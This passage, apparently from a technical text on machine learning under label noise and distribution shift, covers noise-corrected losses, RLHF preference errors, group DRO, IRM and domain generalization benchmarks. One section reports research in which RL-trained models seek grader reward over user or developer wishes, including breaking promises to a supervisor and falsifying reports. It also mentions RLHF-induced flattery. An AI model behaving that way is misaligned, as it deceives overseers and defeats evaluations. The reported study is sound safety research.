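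If 30% of labels are flipped, expected cross-entropy is lowest at about w₁ = 0.049 and w₂ = 0.085. A high score at (20, 0) incurs a large loss when the label is flipped, which keeps w₁ small. The score at (1, 5) must then come mostly from w₂, and this pushes the score at (1, −1) down to −0.04. The model is wrong on half of all inputs, and a larger sample won't help. The correct rule would still have the lower 0–1 risk on the noisy labels, at 30% against 50% for this model.

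If the label errors are symmetric, the sensible response is to collect more data and use either a noise-tolerant loss or a flexible model that does not memorize the flipped labels.

### Errors that depend on the class

Suppose medical records miss a fraction ρ₁ = 0.4 of sick people (label 1) and list a fraction ρ₀ = 0.1 of healthy people (label 0) as sick. If someone with certain symptoms is sick with probability p, the records list that person as sick with probability 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p. This exceeds one half only when p is above 0.8. With enough records and a flexible model, ERM will therefore classify people as healthy whenever their chance of being sick is below 80%.

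Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct this by changing the loss. If y is the recorded label and y′ the other one, the corrected loss of a prediction is

[(1 − ρ_y′) × (loss if the label is y) − ρ_y × (loss if the label is y′)] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Take the 0–1 loss and a model that predicts "sick". Its corrected loss is −0.4/0.5 = −0.8 if the record says sick and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 if it says healthy. Averaging over the recording errors gives back the true loss:

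| Correct label | Listed as sick | Listed as healthy | Expected corrected loss of predicting "sick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0 |
| Healthy | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1 |

The same holds for a prediction of "healthy", so the average corrected loss on the noisy sample is an unbiased estimate of the risk on correct labels. As with importance weights, the estimate is less precise. The corrected losses range from −0.8 to 1.8 instead of from 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires about seven times as many examples for the same margin. Negative losses also cause trouble for large networks, because corrected cross-entropy falls without limit as a network grows more confident in the recorded labels. If the network can memorize those labels, the average corrected loss has no minimum.

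Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method that only reweights the examples. A mistake on a recorded 1 gets the weight (1 + ρ₁ − ρ₀)/2, and a mistake on a recorded 0 gets (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2. Here the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. Recorded 0s get less weight because a recorded "healthy" is quite likely to be a missed illness. With these weights, a wrong prediction adds 0.25 more to the weighted error on average than a right one, whether the person is sick or healthy, so the best model for the weighted noisy labels is also the best model for the correct ones.

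Both methods need the two error rates. Analysts usually estimate them from anchor points, which are inputs whose correct label is certain. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The analyst trains a model to predict the recorded labels, finds the input with the highest predicted probability of a recorded 1, and takes that probability as 1 − ρ₁. People who are certainly sick appear as sick in 60% of records, so ρ₁ = 0.4.

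Without anchor points or some other assumption, the error rates are not identifiable. Suppose the share of recorded 1s varies from 10% for some inputs to 60% for others. The true probabilities could run from 0 to 1, with the records having the error rates above, or they could run from 10% to 60%, with the records being perfect. Any sample is as likely under one explanation as under the other. But the best model predicts 1 when the recorded share is above 35% under the first explanation and above 50% under the second. The running example has no anchor points, since even the common type has label 1 only 90% of the time.

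The usual method also depends on the estimated probability at a single input, which is a weakness because such estimates can improve very slowly when inputs have many features. With 20 features, halving the error can take about four million times as much data. De Juan and colleagues instead select a group of inputs in which one recorded label is as common as possible, and count the labels in that group. The group must contain at least a fixed share γ of all inputs. The random error then falls as 1/√(γn), but if the group contains other classes, more data cannot remove the resulting bias.

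Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing the correction by cross-validation when the label error rates are unknown. That works if the held-out labels are correct. If they have the same errors as the training labels, choosing the setting with the highest accuracy would favour no correction, because the uncorrected model is the best predictor of the recorded labels.

Even with the right rates, nobody can tell which of the model's answers are wrong. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of cases. Only 1% of the labels are wrong, but any of the 91% of patients who test negative could be a missed case. They suggest drawing many plausible versions of the correct labels, training a model on each, and flagging the people for whom mistakes are most likely. A doctor can then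 retest those people or choose not to rely on the model.

Researchers disagree about how often errors depend only on the class. De Juan and colleagues say that methods based on this assumption work in practice even when error rates vary across inputs. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) find it more natural that a blurred picture gets a wrong label more often than a sharp one, and they cite a statistical test that rejects the class-only assumption on real datasets. Both could be right, because an inexact correction can still help. But these methods can't correct an error like world B's, which affects only one type of input.

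### Errors that depend on the input

When the error rates vary with the input, the chance of a recorded 1 at input x is

noisy probability = (1 − ρ₁(x)) × p(x) + ρ₀(x) × (1 − p(x))

where p(x) is the correct probability of label 1. Menon and colleagues study the case where the error rate depends on the input but is the same for both labels and always below 1/2. The more likely label at each input is then still the more likely recorded label. A flexible enough model trained on plenty of noisy data therefore approaches the best classifier for the correct labels.

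Ignoring label errors fails for models that cannot treat inputs separately, because the errors change how much each input counts. A wrong prediction at an input with 40% label noise raises the noisy risk by only a fifth as much as one at an input with no noise. Ignoring the errors also fails when the decision threshold is not one half. For example, if a clinic wants to treat anyone with at least a 10% chance of illness, and 30% of labels flip, the right threshold on the noisy probability is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 34%. The clinic needs to know the error rate to calculate this threshold.

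Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure what the recorded labels still reveal at each input. With two classes, their relative signal strength is

(noisy probability − 1/2) / (correct probability − 1/2), or 0 if this is negative

A strength of 1 means the right answer has as clear a lead among the recorded labels as it would among correct labels. A strength of 0 means the recorded labels are evenly split or a wrong answer leads. With more than two classes, the measure compares the leading class with each of the others and takes the lowest ratio. For example, if the correct class is certain but the recorded labels give it 60% and the other two classes 30% and 10%, the strength is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

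In the running example, flipping 30% of the rare type's labels raises its share of recorded 1s from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, so the strength is (0.38 − 0.5)/(0.2 − 0.5) = 0.4. The table shows the model ERM selects with unlimited data:

| Rare labels flipped | Signal strength | Model chosen | Held-out error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Split rule | 10.5% | 18% |
| 30% | 0.4 | Split rule | 11.4% | 18% |
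| 45% | 0.1 | Split rule | 11.9% | 18% |
| 60% | 0 | Always 1 | 11.7% | 66% |

With enough data, the errors don't change which model is chosen as long as the flip rate is below one half, but they make a wrong choice more likely in a finite sample. A sample of 10,000 contains about 500 rare examples, and at a flip rate of 45%, most of their labels are 1 in about 8% of such samples. Once the flip rate passes one half, the target error rises by 48 points, while the held-out error is slightly lower than at 45%.

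Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can do much about this from noisy data alone. Suppose the signal strength is above some level κ for all but a share ε of inputs. With K classes, for any learning method there is a problem of this kind in which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

(K − 1)/K × ε + a term of order (1/κ) × √(1/n)

Only the second term shrinks as the sample grows. On the weak-signal inputs, the recorded labels may look the same whichever class is correct. If all K classes are equally plausible there, any answer is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. For two classes, this gives an error of ε/2 that more data with noisy labels cannot remove.

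Plain ERM, which ignores the noise, comes close to this limit. If the model class contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, the expected excess error of ERM is at most ε plus a term that shrinks at nearly the same rate. For two classes, the bound has ε rather than ε/2 because a learner who knew which inputs had weak signals could guess at random on those inputs and be right half the time, whereas ERM follows the recorded labels and may be wrong every time. Using a different approach, Im and Grigas similarly find an unavoidable error proportional to the average noise rate.

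These theorems assume that the training and target inputs have the same distribution. If that were true in world B, only 5% of target inputs would have a weak signal, and the fault would lower accuracy by 3 points. But these inputs make up 80% of the target, so the fault lowers accuracy by 48 points. An analyst should therefore check how common weak-signal inputs are in the target when judging how much harm they can do.

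Zhu and colleagues also tested the advice to ignore noise, using versions of the CIFAR image collections with real human labelling errors. They took a network that had learned its features without labels and trained only a linear classifier on top, with no correction for noise. This gave the best results on that benchmark at the time. The classifier's small size probably helped, because it has too few parameters to memorize individual errors, so the result doesn't justify training a whole network until it fits every noisy label.

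The limit applies to a learner with no other information, and assumptions can lower it. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that error rates that vary with the input are not identifiable without some constraint, and assumes that similar inputs have similar error rates. This assumption seems reasonable when the labels come from people who confuse similar-looking pictures. It would not help in world B, because a fault that affects all rare inputs equally satisfies it.

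Knowing who gave each label can help more. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and learns the proportions for each annotator. In one of its datasets, where crowd workers marked personal attacks on Wikipedia talk pages, workers agreed with the reference labels between 9% and 100% of the time. On three datasets with such uneven annotators, the method beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average, although the researchers had deliberately chosen the most and least reliable annotators. The method counts annotators as unreliable when they disagree with a pattern that the others support, so if most annotators make the same mistake, it will count the few who are right as unreliable.

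### Wrong preferences and the reward models trained on them

Shared mistakes are a particular problem in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to a prompt and record which is better. Often another language model does the comparing. A reward model learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices. The language model, called the policy in this setting, then trains to produce responses with high scores. Fitting the reward model is ordinary ERM, usually with cross-entropy and the Bradley–Terry formula:

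probability that response a beats response b = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

Estimates of how many recorded preferences are wrong vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF (a widely used set of human comparisons) and 48% in SHP. Cleanlab relies on a trained model's predictions, so some flagged labels may be correct but hard to predict.

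*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the HH-RLHF test set with three AI models as arbitrators. They judged 18.4% of randomly chosen labels to be wrong, less than half of Cleanlab's figure for the whole dataset. But all three agreed on only 48% of the pairs they reviewed, mainly because they had different thresholds for calling a label wrong. In such cases, the true error rate may be impossible to determine because some pairs have no single correct preference.

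AI graders do not agree closely with people either. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge chose the same response as the human user in 68% of about 155,000 comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A common safeguard is to keep only the labels on which several AI judges agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested this on corrections of grammatical errors. Unanimous AI labels matched the human consensus on 77% of 31 pairs, and split labels matched it on 58% of 19 pairs. These samples are small because the four human annotators often reached no consensus.

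If the errors were random, the reward model would rank responses fairly well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF pairs. With up to 30% of pairs swapped, the smaller of two reward models still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly. The average difference between its scores for the two responses shrank much sooner, halving when 16% were swapped. The formula for symmetric noise would suggest this pattern. With 30% of labels swapped, even the most obvious preference is labeled correctly only 70% of the time, so the best-fitting score difference is at most ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

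With half the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information and accuracy fell to chance. But the correlation between the reward model's scores and response length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when the labels were clean. A policy trained on that reward model would probably learn to write longer answers, even though nothing in the data favoured them.

Real graders also make systematic errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common ones, including preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong answers. Such errors depend on the input, and the signal strength is zero for any comparison in which most graders make the same mistake.

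Collecting more opinions on each pair makes the majority label less accurate when each grader is more likely than not to choose the worse response. If five graders each have an independent 60% chance of choosing it, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the majority chooses it 16% of the time.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction. They suggest that stressful working conditions may cause shared error by changing what raters prefer. If the changes vary between raters and cancel out, collecting more labels reduces their effect. But if the same conditions push most raters in one direction, averaging does not remove the effect, and the reward model learns it. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but they describe how they would. They also review better evidence for another shared error. Studies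 of human preference data found that people tend to favour responses that agree with their own views, and models trained with RLHF tend to flatter users in this way.

### How the policy makes the errors worse

The policy does not simply copy the graders' error rate. RLHF usually penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. The best policy under that penalty is

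new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose 10% of the policy's responses are of a flawed kind, such as confident answers with a made-up fact, and the rest are sound. If graders prefer the flawed kind in 60% of comparisons, the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If they prefer it in 40%, it scores lower by the same amount. Training then changes the share of flawed responses as follows:

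| Penalty β | Graders prefer flawed kind 40% of the time | Graders prefer flawed kind 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 86% |

With a weak penalty, the policy produces almost entirely whichever kind of response most graders prefer. A grader error rate of 40% then does no harm and may go unnoticed, but a rate of 60% makes the policy produce almost entirely the worse kind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work showing that the true quality of real policies' responses can fall as training against an imperfect reward model continues.

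The training also changes the reward model's inputs. In the last row, the flawed kind grows from 10% of the responses that graders compared to 86% of those the policy now writes. This is a covariate shift, as in the running example, but here the learner causes it. Held-out comparisons measure the reward model's accuracy on the old mix, where its mistakes about flawed responses had little effect. The policy may also write responses unlike any in the comparison data, and reweighting cannot help with those. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends repeatedly collecting new comparisons on the policy's current output during training. This addresses the change in inputs, but graders who preferred the flawed kind before will presumably still prefer it.

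Pan and colleagues filter the preference labels instead. Their method matches the reward model's predictions to the recorded labels of similar responses and leaves out the share of the data that is hardest to match. It outperformed other noise-handling methods in their tests. It should work best on isolated errors that conflict with the labels of similar responses. If graders overrate a whole category of response, the wrong labels match those of similar responses, so the filter is unlikely to remove them.

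Wrong preferences in a test set also make a better model look worse. In the audit of HH-RLHF, three recent models disagreed with 73% to 83% of the human labels that the arbitrators had found wrong. Each of those disagreements counted against the model, just as correct answers counted against the split rule in world B. A developer who chose the model with the highest test score would reward agreement with the graders' mistakes.

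### Models that follow the grader

So far the policy has learned the grader's errors without representing the grader. A more capable model might work out what the grader rewards and aim for that directly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what they want, so neither the training reward nor a held-out score from the same grader can be used to tell the two apart.

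*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swap the two styles. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader rewards, the model is sensitive to what the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

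Both preferences have to change together. If the documents described only the grader, a model that wanted to please users might adopt the grader's style, assuming that users liked it too. In an early version of the experiment, this kind of inference made it unclear which party a model was trying to please.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it pointed slightly more to the grader than to the user, even for the version trained to please users. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

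They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

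Preferences about code style are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish the job. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
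|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint was more honest than the other checkpoint when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, but much less honest when they described the opposite. An evaluation that visibly rewarded honesty would therefore have ranked the two checkpoints in the wrong order for any setting where the grader rewarded only results.

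The evidence comes from one training run, and the size of the effect depends on how well each checkpoint learned from the documents. The researchers checked whether later checkpoints simply learn from documents better or reason for longer, and found that neither explained the change. The small movement in conflicts without the grader is also evidence against these explanations. Two other models showed the same pattern after separate training that taught them to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

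Correcting a grader's errors would improve such a model's behavior when it expects that grader to score it, but might not change its behavior elsewhere. The usual remedy for a model that has learned a shortcut is to add training examples on which the shortcut fails. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will also score well on the new examples.

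## Training for a target that cannot be sampled

Importance weights require at least some unlabelled target inputs, and sometimes there are none. The developer of a diagnostic model may not know which hospitals will buy it, and nobody can collect next year's emails. Researchers have proposed other training objectives for this situation, hoping that the resulting models will perform better on the target than models trained to minimize average loss. Each objective relies on an assumption about how the target may differ from the sample.

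### The worst case within a radius

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a set of distributions, and picks the model whose worst result over that set is least bad:

ĥ = the model h in H with the smallest value of [largest R(h, Q) over all distributions Q in the set]

Often the set contains every distribution within some distance r of the training sample, and r is the added information. If the target is in the set, the model's target risk is at most its worst-case risk over the set.

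Li and colleagues give an upper bound on the excess target loss with one term proportional to the distance between the target and the nearest distribution in the set, and another that grows with the radius r. A small radius may leave the target outside the set, while a large one makes the learner give up accuracy to guard against shifts that never happen. The learner cannot determine the right radius from the training sample.

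Even the correct radius may not help. In their example from earlier, the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|, where z is 1 in training and 1.5 on the target. If the analyst knows that no observation will move by more than 0.5, but not in which direction, the worst-case loss is lowest at x = 1. This is also ERM's choice, and the target loss is 0.5. An analyst who also knows that observations can only move upwards would minimize the worst-case loss at x = 0.8, for a target loss of 0.2.

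Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius and limits how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. In their analysis, DRO is preferable when the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when the analyst knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

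With the 0–1 loss, DRO can choose the same model as minimizing risk on S. Suppose we measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The worst distribution within r of S is the one that shifts a share r of the probability from examples the model gets right to examples it gets wrong. Worst-case risk is therefore R(h, S) + r, up to a maximum of 1, and adding the same r to every model's risk does not change their order. In the original running example, where every model must give all inputs the same label, S and T are 0.75 apart. At that radius the worst-case risk is 88.5% for "always 1" and 100% for "always 0", so DRO still chooses "always 1", which is the worse model for the target.

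### The worst group

A radius treats all shifts of the same size alike, including implausible ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use prior knowledge to choose a narrower set. They divide the training examples into groups and allow the target to be any mixture of those groups. A mixture's risk is an average of the group risks, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Group DRO therefore minimizes

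largest value of R(h, group g) over all groups g

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then updates the model using the weighted loss. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model can make predictions without one.

In the original running example, the natural groups are the two types:

| Model | Error, common type | Error, rare type | Worst group | Target error |
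|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 10% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Always 0 | 90% | 20% | 90% | 34% |

Group DRO picks "always 1", the wrong model for this target, because it also guards against a population made up entirely of common inputs. If the analyst could rule out populations in which less than a seventh of inputs are rare, the worst-case error of "always 0" would fall below 80% and group DRO would pick it instead. A model that answered by coin flip would have an error of 50% in each group, which beats both models on this objective.

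In worlds A and B, where the model may treat the types separately, the worst-group error on recorded labels is 44% for "always 1" and 56% for the split rule, so group DRO picks "always 1" in both. This is the right choice in world A, but in world B its true error on the rare type is 80%, which exceeds the apparent limit of 44%. Group DRO can also fail when the groups are uninformative. If the groups were two hospitals that both had 95% common inputs, the worst-group loss would equal the average loss, and group DRO would do the same as ERM.

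Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the label. The groups are the combinations of label and cue. In Waterbirds, they pasted birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

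At first, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but did almost nothing on the other two datasets. The networks fitted nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and there was nothing left to correct. Importance weights lose their effect in large networks for a similar reason, and the same remedies worked here. With a strong penalty on large network weights, group DRO's accuracy on the worst CelebA group rose from 41.1% to 86.7%. The same penalty made ERM worse on that group, because a model that could no longer fit every example fitted the rare ones poorly.

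The final comparison tuned all the methods and included a version that gives every group equal total weight:

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal weights | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

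These are large gains for a small loss in average accuracy, and on the two image datasets equal weights achieve most of the gains. However, the researchers knew the misleading cue in advance and had examples of every group, so the experiments do not show how the method would handle a cue that nobody had thought to label.

### Predictors that hold across environments

Sometimes the analyst cannot name the misleading cue but does know where each example came from. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) suppose that the training data come from several environments, such as different places or years. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from another, while the shape of a cow is the same in both. If the link between background and label differs between training environments, it may differ again in the target population, so the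 learner should ignore the background.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the input on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Enforcing this exactly is very hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

sum over environments e of [R(h, e) + λ × (slope of R(w × h, e) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

Here w multiplies the model's output. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero, so the model is not optimal there. The setting λ determines how much a nonzero slope counts relative to the ordinary loss.

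A regression example from the paper illustrates the method's goal. The label y is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is y plus noise with variance 1. Both x₁ and the noise in y have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least squares with both inputs gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Least squares with x₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both, so an invariant predictor uses only x₁.

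Giving up x₂ raises the mean squared error in training from below 1 to between 10 and 20. But ERM on the pooled data gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.94. If the noise in x₂ has variance 100 on the target, the ERM rule's error there is about 88, while the error of the rule based on x₁ is no higher than in training.

Minimizing the worst environment's loss would not find that rule. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, the minimizer is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In this example, minimizing any such average gives x₂ a large coefficient.

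IRM adds environment labels and the assumption that useful relations stay the same everywhere while misleading ones vary within the training data. World B could violate this assumption. If every hospital in the sample used the faulty recording system, the wrong labels for the rare type would be equally common in all of them, and nothing in the data would lead IRM to reject the pattern.

The number of environments matters too. The main guarantee in the original paper covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse environments, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many are enough in a model where some features have a fixed relation to the label and d others have a relation that varies by environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there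 are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training risk than the best invariant one. Images may have thousands of varying features, and few datasets have that many environments.

Their result for non-linear models is less favorable to IRM. They construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor in the training environments. In an environment different enough from those, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly all inputs, and if the misleading relations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. More data per environment would not help, since the analysis already assumes an infinite amount. The construction shows that such a predictor exists, though training may not find it.

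### Comparisons with well-tuned plain minimization

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for unseen targets but had tested them under inconsistent conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. It has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each network on all but one of a dataset's domains and measured its accuracy on the one left out. They compared ERM with eight specialized methods, using the same networks and 20 random choices of settings for each, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

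When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings by held-out accuracy on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains. The best specialized method reached 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO, with domains as groups, 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. ERM also outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to a larger network, more varied image distortions in training, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They add that the same changes might help other methods.

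On Colored MNIST, one of the datasets, ERM tied with the special methods but did poorly. The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape is right 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. When the third domain is hidden, colour agrees with the training labels 85% of the time, so the best rule for the training data follows colour and is right only 10% of the time on the hidden domain. When either of the other domains is hidden, the best rule follows shape. Using the best training rule each time would give accuracies of 10%, 75% and 75%, an average of 53.3%. ERM's actual average was 52.0%. The special methods were all within half a point of ERM, so they probably failed on the same domain.

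IRM did much better on Colored MNIST when the researchers chose its settings using labelled examples from the hidden domain. It scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ERM tuned the same way. Training with IRM's objective can therefore produce the right predictor, but without target labels nobody could tell which settings would produce it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

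Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, give a theoretical reason for the tie. They prove that, without knowledge of the target, no method of learning a representation can be better for every target than one that maps all inputs to the same value. For every target outside the training inputs where the learned representation is better, there are many where it is worse. They then added knowledge by starting from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text, and improved on the existing DomainBed results. A photograph and a sketch of a dog tend to have similar captions, so captions help a model learn what the domains have in common.

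*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which compares nine methods that combine several kinds of input, attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It also notes that even methods that do well on synthetic tasks still have large losses on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets.

Methods with some access to the target population have made the largest recent gains. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tests methods given very few unlabelled target inputs. Some did worse than ERM, because making inputs from different domains look alike can align the misleading cue instead of the useful features. The paper's own robust method raised target accuracy over ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but only 6.6% on Colored MNIST.

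More varied training data can also help with unfamiliar cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, using examples in which a known cue was misleading. The more kinds of misleading cue the training set contained, the better the models did on kinds they had not seen, but their accuracy on ordinary images fell.

### When plain minimization finds the stable relation

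In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (January 2026), Zheng and Teng try to explain why ERM does so well. They argue that large differences between the training environments push ERM towards an invariant predictor. They prove that ERM finds one if the inputs include all the direct causes of the label and the causal relation is linear and never changes, but concede that few real datasets meet these conditions.

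They compared ten methods on Colored MNIST, always testing on the domain where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The last column adds what the best rule for the pooled training data would score there:

| Colour agreement in the two training domains | ERM | IRM | Best rule for the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3% | 15.2% | 10% |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% | 75% |

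ERM improves when the training domains differ more, apparently because colour becomes less reliable on average. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the first row and 70% in the second, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time. Training on two identical domains, each with 70% colour agreement, would favour shape just as much.

Their regression experiment has the same problem. As in the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, one input is the label plus noise. With three environments, the noise variances are 1, 2 and 3, and pooled least squares gives the input a coefficient of 1/3. With thirty environments and variances from 1 to 30, the coefficient falls to 0.06. A single environment with a noise variance of 15.5 would give the same result.

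The paper's general theorems do not settle the matter because they can't be right as written. They state that, under certain conditions, any estimate will be close to the correct rule in most environments if the environments differ enough. But "any estimate" includes a rule that always gives the wrong answer. The lemma quoted in the appendix sets a minimum error for estimates, which does not help prove a maximum.

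Average reliability also explains an earlier result. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, methods still did badly on the reversed domain. When it agreed only 20% of the time, the gap between domains mostly closed. With the reversed domain held out, colour agrees with the label in an average of 80% of training examples in the first case, above the 75% for shape, and 63% in the second. Adding a training domain where a cue fails can therefore help more than a new objective, but finding one requires knowing which cue might fail.

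### Target accuracy that rises in line with held-out accuracy

If ordinary improvements to a model carry over to the target, special objectives matter less. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence of this in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to modern neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data and on a shifted test set, then converted both accuracies to a probit scale. The scale replaces a percentage with the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2.

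On this scale, the points lay close to a straight line for many shifts. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in target accuracy for the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, and 98.4% for satellite images taken in later years. Changing a network's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

They also give a simple model of when to expect this. Each of two classes has inputs that follow a bell curve in many dimensions. On the target, the distance between the class centres is multiplied by α, the spread is multiplied by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

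probit(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(held-out accuracy)

With α/γ = 0.7, this gives:

| Held-out accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 94.8% |

The random movement has little effect because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one direction a given classifier uses. This argument fails if the movement depends on the classifier, as it would if an adversary chose it, or if the shift changes the spread by different amounts in different directions.

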